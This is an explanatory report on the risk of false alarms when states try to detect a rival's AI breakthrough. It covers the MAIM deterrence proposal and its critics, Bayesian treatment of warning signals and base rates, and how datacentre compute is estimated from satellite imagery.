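# False alarms in detecting a rival state's AI breakthrough

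## What the alarm would report and why states might act on it

The United States and China compete over artificial intelligence, and each monitors the other's progress. Some strategists want governments to decide in advance how to respond if a rival pulls decisively ahead. Any such plan depends on a warning, which may be wrong. A false alarm here is a mistaken warning that a rival state has made an AI breakthrough or is about to make one. The subject belongs partly to intelligence work and partly to deterrence theory. Most of the historical evidence comes from the Cold War, when governments had to judge missile warnings and secret weapons programmes with little information.

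Suppose that satellites photograph a large new computing site in a rival's interior, with its own power station. An informant reports that the laboratory using the site has built an AI that now runs the laboratory's research by itself. Two years earlier, the government receiving these reports approved a plan that authorises sabotage once a rival has such a system. Its officials must decide whether the plan now applies. The photographs are good, but they show only buildings and cooling equipment. The informant could be right, but he may have taken a manager's boast at face value or be working for the rival. The plan seemed precise when officials wrote it, but it gives no figure for how sure they have to be.

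### Terms and outcomes

An AI breakthrough here means an advance that would give one state, before its rival, AI that can do most human intellectual work or sharply speed up AI research. If both states reach that point together, neither has a breakthrough over the other. An indicator is an observable event or quantity that a warning system monitors because analysts think it accompanies a breakthrough. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts or authorises a response when it is met. In the case above, the computing site is an indicator, and the clause about an AI that does its own research is the trigger.

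Four outcomes are possible.

| | A breakthrough has happened or is imminent | No breakthrough has happened or is imminent |
|---|---|---|
| **Usable warning** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **No warning, or one too late to use** | Miss | Correct silence |

Officials can see which row they are in but not which column. They may never learn the column, because if saboteurs wreck a project halfway, nobody can prove what it would have become.

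### A plan that runs on observation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known scheme for acting on such an alarm. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). They argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. If that state lost control of the AI instead, everyone would be in danger. Rivals have a motive to stop the project in either case, and a state that expects them to do so has reason to reconsider starting it.

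Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, which is AI research and development that runs without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. To learn whether a rival has started an intelligence recursion, a state would spy on developers' workplace messages, personal devices and facilities. It would also watch the rival's compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, because advanced AI needs a great deal of it in places that satellites can photograph.

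The mildest threatened response is espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, by stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), spoiling its training, or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on datacentres and power plants are more severe, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. The most severe responses are strikes on many datacentres at once, or threats against assets unrelated to AI.

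All of this depends on what the watching state believes. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". A mistaken belief leads the rival to escalate in the same way as a correct one. Frequent mistakes would also undermine the deterrent, since a government that expects attacks on its ordinary datacentres gains little safety by avoiding dangerous research.

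*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, acknowledges part of this problem. It recommends that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody disables a datacentre that only serves consumers. It cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. It also suggests AI inspectors that would examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site complied, though it describes this idea as speculative.

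MAIM requires a harder judgment from the watching state than nuclear deterrence does. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate, so it has to know that an attack has taken place. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) acknowledges that MAIM is instead a threat to pre-empt. The watching state therefore has to judge what an unfinished project will become.

### The dispute over whether anyone could see it

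Jason Ross Arnold thinks observation is MAIM's critical weakness. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling high-end chips, concluding that China is surging ahead, and setting sabotage plans in motion. The alarm is false, because the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. He also imagines the opposite error, in which American agencies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory is using a powerful new model design.

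Both errors follow from the first of his four problems, which is that compute, chips and datacentres are poor proxies for progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much and leave far less physical evidence to photograph. His real-world example is DeepSeek-R1, the cheaply trained Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025.

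The second problem is that, if progress comes in spurts, a breakthrough could be completed too soon after its first sign for espionage or inspection to work. A government with ambiguous evidence then has to choose between waiting for better information and attacking on what it has. It also knows that its rival is weighing the same choice, which adds to the pressure to attack first.

Arnold notes that China would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that build frontier models, many of them across several sites. Their security is lax, so he still expects China to have an easier task than the United States. Chinese companies release more of their models openly, but their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. The two governments would therefore have evidence of different quality and could disagree about whether the same plan is safe or reckless.

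Finally, Arnold argues that spying can itself cause the crisis. An agent placed to monitor a laboratory is also well placed to steal from it, and the target cannot easily tell which he intends. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information about its progress. Arnold relies on reasoning and a single real episode, which show that both kinds of error are possible but not how common either would be.

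*Refining MAIM* (2025) raises a different objection, which concerns the trigger. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours halting the development of smarter-than-human AI. Deterrence needs a red line, and MIRI sets three conditions for one: a state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, others can monitor the line, and the deterring state can communicate it clearly. Automated AI research meets these conditions poorly. It comes very late, perhaps just before the outcome that everyone fears, and it is only a short step from permitted work such as autonomous programming. A rival can also approach it in small steps. AI already speeds up AI researchers, and if that help grows smoothly, an outside government may never be able to identify a day on which the line was crossed.

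MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular. A state is supposed to gain access to its rival's laboratories by threatening sabotage, but without that access it cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

MIRI proposes moving the line back to things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. This would make the trigger much easier to verify, but it would also change what the alarm reports. Satellite images can show that a rival has built a very large datacentre, and under MIRI's rule that alone would justify a response, whether or not a breakthrough was near. MIRI accepts that the earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

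Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in September 2025. They argue that poor visibility and sudden advances make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that rivals would be tempted to strike early even without a written plan. They defend recursion as a usable red line because disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs is engineering the next generation without people, and because most projections give rivals months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They add that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies.

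The first of these replies is fair, but if every version of the race suffers from poor visibility, then so does MAIM, and that is what matters for false alarms. The cyberattack comparison is weaker, because a victim knows when its power grid goes down. A vague red line may well frighten a rival, but it doesn't help officials decide whether the rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that when other communication fails, an early act of sabotage can signal to the rival that it has gone too far. After a false alarm, the sabotage would hit a government that had crossed no red line and might reasonably see it as aggression.

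### Four phases that may blur

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes up the same rivalry without committing itself to MAIM. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Stokes defines as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. He does not predict when AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists and asks what Washington and Beijing would have to decide in each of four phases:

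1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of it.
3. One state has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

In these terms, an alarm is a claim that the rival has moved from one phase to the next, and the right response depends heavily on which phase it has entered. Stokes recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which makes sense only before the third phase. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which applies to the third phase. Officials who mistook one phase for another could choose the wrong plan even if they were right that something important had happened.

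The study warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if the emergence of AGI turns out to be "neither discrete nor observable". It therefore calls for a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds in frontier systems. It also plays down the advantage of having AGI, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at reasonable cost, and Stokes expects that states will sometimes fail to do so. If he is right, missing a breakthrough would do less harm than MAIM's proposers fear, and the case for acting on doubtful evidence is weaker.

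### Why there is no agreed sign

Seismologists can usually tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, and the explosion may leak radioactive gases that distant sensors can detect. Governments argue about marginal cases, but they agree on what they are looking for.

An AI breakthrough produces no distinctive physical signal like the tremor from an underground nuclear test. The chips, buildings and electricity it would require are also used for chatbots and cloud services. Identifying a breakthrough means testing what the software can do, and even its developers may not know at first. MIRI notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training, through further training and added tools. Even a spy who stole a finished model might not be able to tell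 whether it was a breakthrough.

Governments also lack a shared definition that would tell them when to stop testing. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves dismiss "AGI" as too empty a threshold to shape a rival's expectations. Fully autonomous research is more clearly defined, but autonomy is a matter of degree, and a laboratory in which people still approve a few decisions a week would fall just short of full autonomy while posing much the same threat.

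### How large the American lead is

Released models are the easy case, because outsiders can test them directly. Estimates of the gap between the two countries still disagree.

Estimates that express the gap in time mostly fall between four and nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The gap looks smaller on cyber skills alone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, perform like closed models released four to seven months before them. Most recently,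 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months.

Estimates in percentages give a different impression. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, Business Today (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of about 3% in October. These percentages cannot be converted into months, because a few points on a test can represent half a year of work, particularly where the best models already score close to the maximum.

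One week in July 2026 showed how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of test. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding, and Axios ran the news under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Seven days after the release, government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 software-exploitation tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. The two results measured different skills and both may be accurate, but an official who had seen only the first could have concluded that the American lead was gone.

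Analysts disagree about how much a lead of some months should worry anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja report that two other critics of MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, cite the narrow gap as a reason to doubt that either state could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state which automated its AI research could leap ahead from a small lead. Observers could not settle that question in time from public model rankings, because such a recursion would begin inside a laboratory, with a system no outsider had tested.

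## From a signal to a probability

A government that cannot test its rival's hidden system has to judge it from indirect signs, such as a new building or a rumour. Suppose that analysts have a warning system that would detect 90% of real breakthroughs but also goes off in 5% of the quarters (three-month periods) that contain none. If only one quarter in a hundred contains a breakthrough, the probability of a breakthrough when the alarm goes off is about 15%, though it is easy to mistake the 90% detection rate for that probability.

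In 1,000 quarters there would be about ten breakthroughs, and the system would catch nine of them. It would also go off in about 50 of the 990 quarters without one, so nine of its roughly 59 alarms would be real.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result for any set of rates. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

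new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds come from the base rate, which is the probability of a breakthrough before the alarm. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Multiplying the old odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives new odds of 18 to 99, which is a probability of about 15%.

The alarm raises the estimated probability of a breakthrough fifteenfold, to 15%, so it is still probably false. Whether 15% is enough to act on depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm and from ignoring a real one.

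A quarter without an alarm lowers the probability of a breakthrough from 1% to about 0.1%, because the system stays quiet in 10% of quarters with a breakthrough and 95% of quarters without one. This reassurance depends on the hit rate really being 90%.

### Second signals

Suppose a second signal arrives with the same hit rate and false-positive rate as the first. If the two are independent, the odds grow by another factor of 18, to 324:99, and the probability rises to about 77%.

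Two signals are independent here if they don't tend to be wrong together, even if a real breakthrough would produce both. If two agencies have unknowingly interviewed the same informant, the second report would arrive whether or not he was right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 15%.

Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that when the first signal is false, the second appears half the time instead of 5%. Its likelihood ratio drops from 18 to 1.8, and the probability rises only to about 25%. A large delivery of chips could easily produce this pattern, because it would fill a datacentre, raise the site's power use and start rumours among the staff. An analyst who treated these as three independent signs would be badly overconfident. A rival that wanted to fake a breakthrough could also feed several channels at once.

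### Repeated reviews

Analysts would review the evidence repeatedly, so even a 5% false-positive rate per review can make a false alarm likely over time. If they review it every month, the chance of getting through a year without a false alarm is 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one. Over five years, that chance rises to 95%. Keeping the yearly chance down to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.4% per review.

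More frequent reviews also lower the base rate for each review. A 1% chance of a breakthrough per quarter is about 0.33% per month, so a monthly alarm of the same quality means only a 6% chance that one happened that month.

These calculations assume that mistakes in different months are unrelated. But if analysts misread one building, that mistake may set off the alarm every month until somebody corrects it. False alarms would then occur in fewer years but recur within those years, and officials could take the repetition as confirmation.

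### Where to set the threshold

Most indicators are matters of degree. A site may draw slightly more power than analysts expected or ten times as much, and somebody has to set the threshold for raising the alarm. A lower threshold catches more breakthroughs but produces more false alarms. The table shows how an invented warning system performs at different thresholds, with a base rate of 1% per period.

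| Threshold | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of a false alarm in twelve reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 30% | 3% | 99% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 15% | 46% |
| High | 50% | 0.5% | 50% | 6% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve. To get more hits without more false alarms, a government needs better evidence, which raises the curve. Performance is usually summarized by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a real breakthrough scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one. The area is 50% for a coin toss and 100% for a perfect detector.

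### A search for missile sites

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare enough. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, using satellite images of about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China. They trained a neural network on 94 Chinese missile sites outside that area. In tests, the area under its ROC curve was 99.9%.

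They then ran it on 19.7 million small, overlapping image tiles. They judged that a 50% confidence threshold would produce too many false positives to be practical, so they set it at 99%. The network still flagged 9,278 tiles. A second program merged neighbouring detections and discarded isolated ones, which left 2,079 candidate sites.

The area contained 16 real sites. Fourteen were already known, and three students searching the images by eye had found the other two. Fifteen of the 16 were among the candidates, so fewer than 1% of the candidates were real. The network had also detected the 16th site with 99.999% confidence, but in only one tile, and the second program, which was meant to reduce false alarms, discarded it as noise.

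The searched land would hold about 1.35 million tile-sized squares, or one real site for every 85,000. The software found 15 of the 16 sites and wrongly flagged about 0.15% of the other squares, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of 600. That is more than thirty times the ratio for the alarm in the worked example, but over 99% of the candidates were still false.

A quick second look at the candidates made the search useful. Two experienced reviewers went through all of them in 43 minutes on average, and both accepted the 15 real sites and nothing else. Four novices took about as long. On average, they found 86% of the real sites, and 95% of the sites they accepted were real. Searching the area by eye had taken about 60 hours, with nearly the same accuracy.

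An AI alarm would be much harder to check this way, because a breakthrough has no visible mark like the ring of launch pads at a missile site. Marcum and colleagues also knew where the real sites were, so they could count their mistakes.

The network's test results were still a poor guide to how it would perform in the search. On test images, it had a false-positive rate of 1.6% at the 99% threshold. At that rate it would have flagged about 315,000 tiles in the search, but it flagged fewer than 10,000. The test rate was too high in this case, but an error rate measured on one set of cases can also be too low for another.

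Nobody can measure a hit rate for AI breakthroughs, since there are no past cases to detect. Analysts can measure the false-positive rate more easily, by applying a proposed indicator to past years and counting how often it would have gone off. They would need to update that count regularly, because large datacentres are becoming more common and an indicator that was rare in 2023 may be routine now.

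### A base rate without any cases

The base rate is the least certain number in the calculation, and the resulting probability depends heavily on it. The next table keeps the hit rate at 90% and the false-positive rate at 5%.

| Base rate per quarter | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

Two officials could agree about the quality of a signal and still disagree about whether a breakthrough has probably happened, because they began with different estimates of its probability. An official who began at 0.1% would still find a breakthrough unlikely after two independent alarms, while one who began at 10% would find it more likely than not after a single alarm.

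The oldest method for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. The result depends on when the count starts, which the rule doesn't specify. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI in 1956 gives roughly 280 quarters without a breakthrough, and so a probability of 1 in 282, or about 0.35%, for the next quarter. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives 1 in 18, or nearly 6%.

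Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, objected to the rule on other grounds. Applied to AI from the beginning, it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of work, and it would give the same forecast for a ladder to the moon. In 2021 he tried to improve on it with four groups of comparable developments:

- ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build
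- developments that transformed work and society, for which he found only two good candidates, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions
- other exciting technologies that scientists are working towards
- notable mathematical conjectures

Davidson gave most weight to the ambitious technologies and then adjusted for the rapid growth in AI researchers and computation. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. Spread evenly, 8% is about 0.13% per quarter. He deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were, so his estimate is best read as a 2021 starting point that later progress should have raised.

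Another starting point is how often technology jumps suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 historical trends, from bridge spans to explosives. It looked for clear breaks in which at least a century of progress, at the earlier pace, came at once. Nuclear weapons were one, worth about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. Such breaks occurred about 0.001 times per trend per year, or a 0.025% chance per trend per quarter. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

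That bound may be too low for an AI breakthrough. A state might reach one first with steady progress and a lead of a few months, without a century's jump.

Forecasts use current evidence and give much higher numbers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,700 people have predicted when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. Their median is June 2028, and the middle half of the distribution runs from November 2026 to March 2032. That implies a roughly 6% chance of an announcement each quarter until the median date. But "weakly general" AI is a lower bar than AGI, a system from any developer would count, and a secret system would count only once announced.

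Such forecasts also change quickly. Between 2020 and 2025, AI researchers' median forecast for AGI moved from the 2040s to around 2030, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* (2025). A base rate that officials wrote into a plan in 2020 would have been badly out of date by 2025.

To use a forecast of this kind, a government also has to estimate who will get there first, because a state that is behind has more reason to believe its alarms. If the 6% is right and China has a one in ten chance of beating the United States, Washington's base rate for a Chinese breakthrough is 0.6% per quarter, and an alarm of the usual quality has a 10% chance of being real. Beijing's base rate for an American breakthrough is 5.4% per quarter, so the same alarm there has about a 50% chance of being real.

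### Whether China is seeking AGI

China's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first depends partly on whether it is trying to, and specialists disagree about that. The more common view has been that it isn't. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) reports that most of the country's influential policy advisers are unconvinced that AGI is imminent, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national target. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and government services. Spending is consistent with this view, since Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while four American companies planned $650 billion for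 2026 alone. But China's lower spending may reflect its means more than its aims, because Chinese companies have less capital and American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, draws the opposite conclusion from the official record. He argues that AGI is a top priority for the Communist Party, and that using AI across the economy and advancing its frontier are parts of one strategy. His evidence includes a state-backed institute for general AI, founded in Beijing in 2020, and a 2025 national plan with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Much of this depends on interpretation. For instance, Johnson concedes that Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term AGI, but he thinks the speech presupposed the goal of achieving it.

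Translation adds to the difficulty, because the same Chinese phrase can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence". In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian thinks that readers could safely assume the first meaning in 2017, which weakens the early part of Johnson's case, but that they no longer can. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the government to "explore pathways" towards AGI and lists general-purpose models separately. But the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI is near and decisive.

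Opinion has shifted since then, more about companies than about the state. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports weakening confidence that China is uninterested in AGI, partly because of a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder committed himself to building it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to help a huge number of industries. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, whom Thompson also interviewed, thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier.

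The disagreement makes a large difference to the formula's result. Suppose the base rate is 1% per quarter if China is seriously pursuing AGI and 0.1% if it is not. The chance of a breakthrough after an alarm is then 15% on the first view and under 2% on the second. An official who thinks the two views equally likely should average the base rates to get 0.55%, which gives a chance of about 9% after an alarm.

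Declared aims may be a poor guide to that base rate. Qian points out that Chinese laboratories are already doing work that Americans would call a step towards self-improving AI, though the laboratories don't use the term. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Companies have ordinary business reasons to automate programming and research, so China could come close to a breakthrough without its government setting out to make one.

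Official language still deserves some weight, but analysts should count it only once. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". An analyst might reasonably take the article as a sign that Chinese leaders now expect very powerful AI, and raise the base rate for a breakthrough. If a colleague then lists it as an indicator that a breakthrough is near, the same evidence raises the odds twice.

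## Computing facilities and power use

Outsiders can measure compute better than any other sign of AI progress, because satellites can photograph the buildings that hold the chips. But a government worried about a breakthrough wants to know what the AI inside can do. To infer this from a photograph, analysts have to find the site, count its cooling units, estimate its power use, convert that into a number of chips, and then judge who uses the chips, for what purpose and with what result. Every step introduces errors, and the photograph provides almost no evidence about the chips' users, purpose or results.

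Epoch AI publishes its method for the earlier steps, so outsiders can see how large the errors are. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the database's 96 sites are in the United States, so the public probably knows about less than 46% of China's AI compute.

### From a photograph to a number of chips

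The search for a datacentre usually starts with written sources. Epoch first learned of Amazon's datacentres in Mississippi from the New York Times. Its researchers then scanned satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. To tell a datacentre from a warehouse or factory, they look for the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

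This approach misses sites that nobody has written about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding unknown datacentres and much better for following construction at a known site. Chinese sites pose an extra difficulty because their substations are often indoors.

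Written sources can also make a project look further along than it is. In April 2025 Khazna, a company building a 100-megawatt (MW) datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with a satellite image taken 18 days earlier, in which parts of the foundations were still missing. The steel seemed unfinished even in August, though Khazna may have meant something narrower by its claim. The company had first promised to open the site by September 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase. A foreign analyst who trusted the first date would have expected the site to be running more than a year too early.

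Permits can also understate the equipment at a site. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35.

Once analysts have found a site, they count its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. One building at Google's datacentre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these features, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

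According to product specifications, a facility's real cooling capacity could be as much as double or half what Epoch's model predicts. Where Epoch had other figures for comparison, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of them. But Epoch had used those same figures to tune the model, so errors at new sites may be larger. A further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

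Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater datacentre in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated power use at 1.5 gigawatts (GW). The researchers noticed the error because no building of that size could plausibly use so much. They might have missed an error that only doubled the figure, which could still be enough to alarm a government. Amazon's standard buildings can lead to underestimates, because they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

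The next calculation is from cooling to power:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because lights and power supplies also give off heat. Epoch AI assumes by default that a whole Google facility draws 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment. Cooling capacity lies between those two amounts, so the Omaha building's computing equipment can draw between about 175 and 210 MW. Epoch's *Google Omaha* (updated in September 2026) gives 237 MW for the whole site.

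Other kinds of evidence can narrow estimates of a facility's power use. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch's six sources gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW for each building's total power. Its estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. A rival's secret site would more often resemble Colossus, with a wide range of estimates, or have no published figure at all.

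These numbers describe what a site could draw. Epoch AI notes that average use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, and a new building may draw almost nothing. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW unit at the Vineland datacentre that was due to start in October 2025. Cooling units covered the roof, but when SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, flew a drone with a thermal camera over the building, all of them were cold. Anyone counting the cooling units in a photograph would have wrongly concluded that the owner had 50 MW of working compute there.

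Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the electrical power for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment. It seldom knows which chips a building contains, so it usually infers them from what the owner had acquired a quarter earlier. For Omaha, it assumes four types of Google's own chips and estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022.

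Estimating a site's compute from its power use depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt, up from about 840 now. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could therefore misjudge the compute by a factor of 2.7. If the power estimate were also off by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the compute estimate would be wrong almost fourfold. Differences in chips already change the ranking of the largest sites. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power in Epoch's database, at 1,037 MW, but Colossus 2 in Memphis has about a third more compute on 946 MW.

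A Chinese site's power use would probably be harder to convert into an estimate of its computing capacity, because the site might contain smuggled H100s, the weaker H20s that Nvidia designed to satisfy American export rules, or Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast as the H20 on AI calculations.

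A facility's users are harder to identify than its chips. Epoch lists the user of the Omaha site as Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but marks the entry "speculative". Companies rent compute from one another and often keep the arrangements secret. Epoch knows who owns the Omaha site and still has to guess who uses it, so an intelligence agency looking at an unmarked building deep inside a rival state will often have to guess too.

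Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a large military complex under construction in China may partly serve as cover for a datacentre campus devoted to AGI. He acknowledges that he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that he isn't a specialist and that a covert programme would try to hide the evidence. It would, but that cannot support the theory. Seeing no cooling equipment, for example, leaves the theory's probability unchanged if a secret datacentre would hide that equipment perfectly, and should lower it slightly if the concealment would be imperfect.

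### How small a site can be and still show

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well satellites and other methods could find undeclared AI chips if states agreed to limit such chips. They concluded that sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable when nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a large array beside such a small building would look unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

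The 10 MW figure is based on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built software to recognise datacentres in satellite images. It found every datacentre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites he tested or how often the software mistook another building for a datacentre.

The missing sample size matters because a perfect score means little if the sample was small. Software that finds only 86% of large sites would still find 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. The missing false-positive rate is a more serious gap, because nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio without it. In the search for Chinese missile sites, an excellent detector still produced thousands of false candidates.

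The 10 MW limit is also approximate. The largest site the software missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so detection could begin to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But newer chips increase the computing power that a site below the limit can hold. At the density Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

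It is unknown whether 10,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for a breakthrough, but their training capacity can be compared with proposed limits. Four of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would forbid training runs above a fixed number of calculations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If the chips worked at 40% of their theoretical speed, a site of that size would reach the lowest limit in about a day and a half and the highest in about four years. Satellites could therefore find most sites that could quickly exceed the highest limit, but many sites able to exceed the lowest would be too small to notice.

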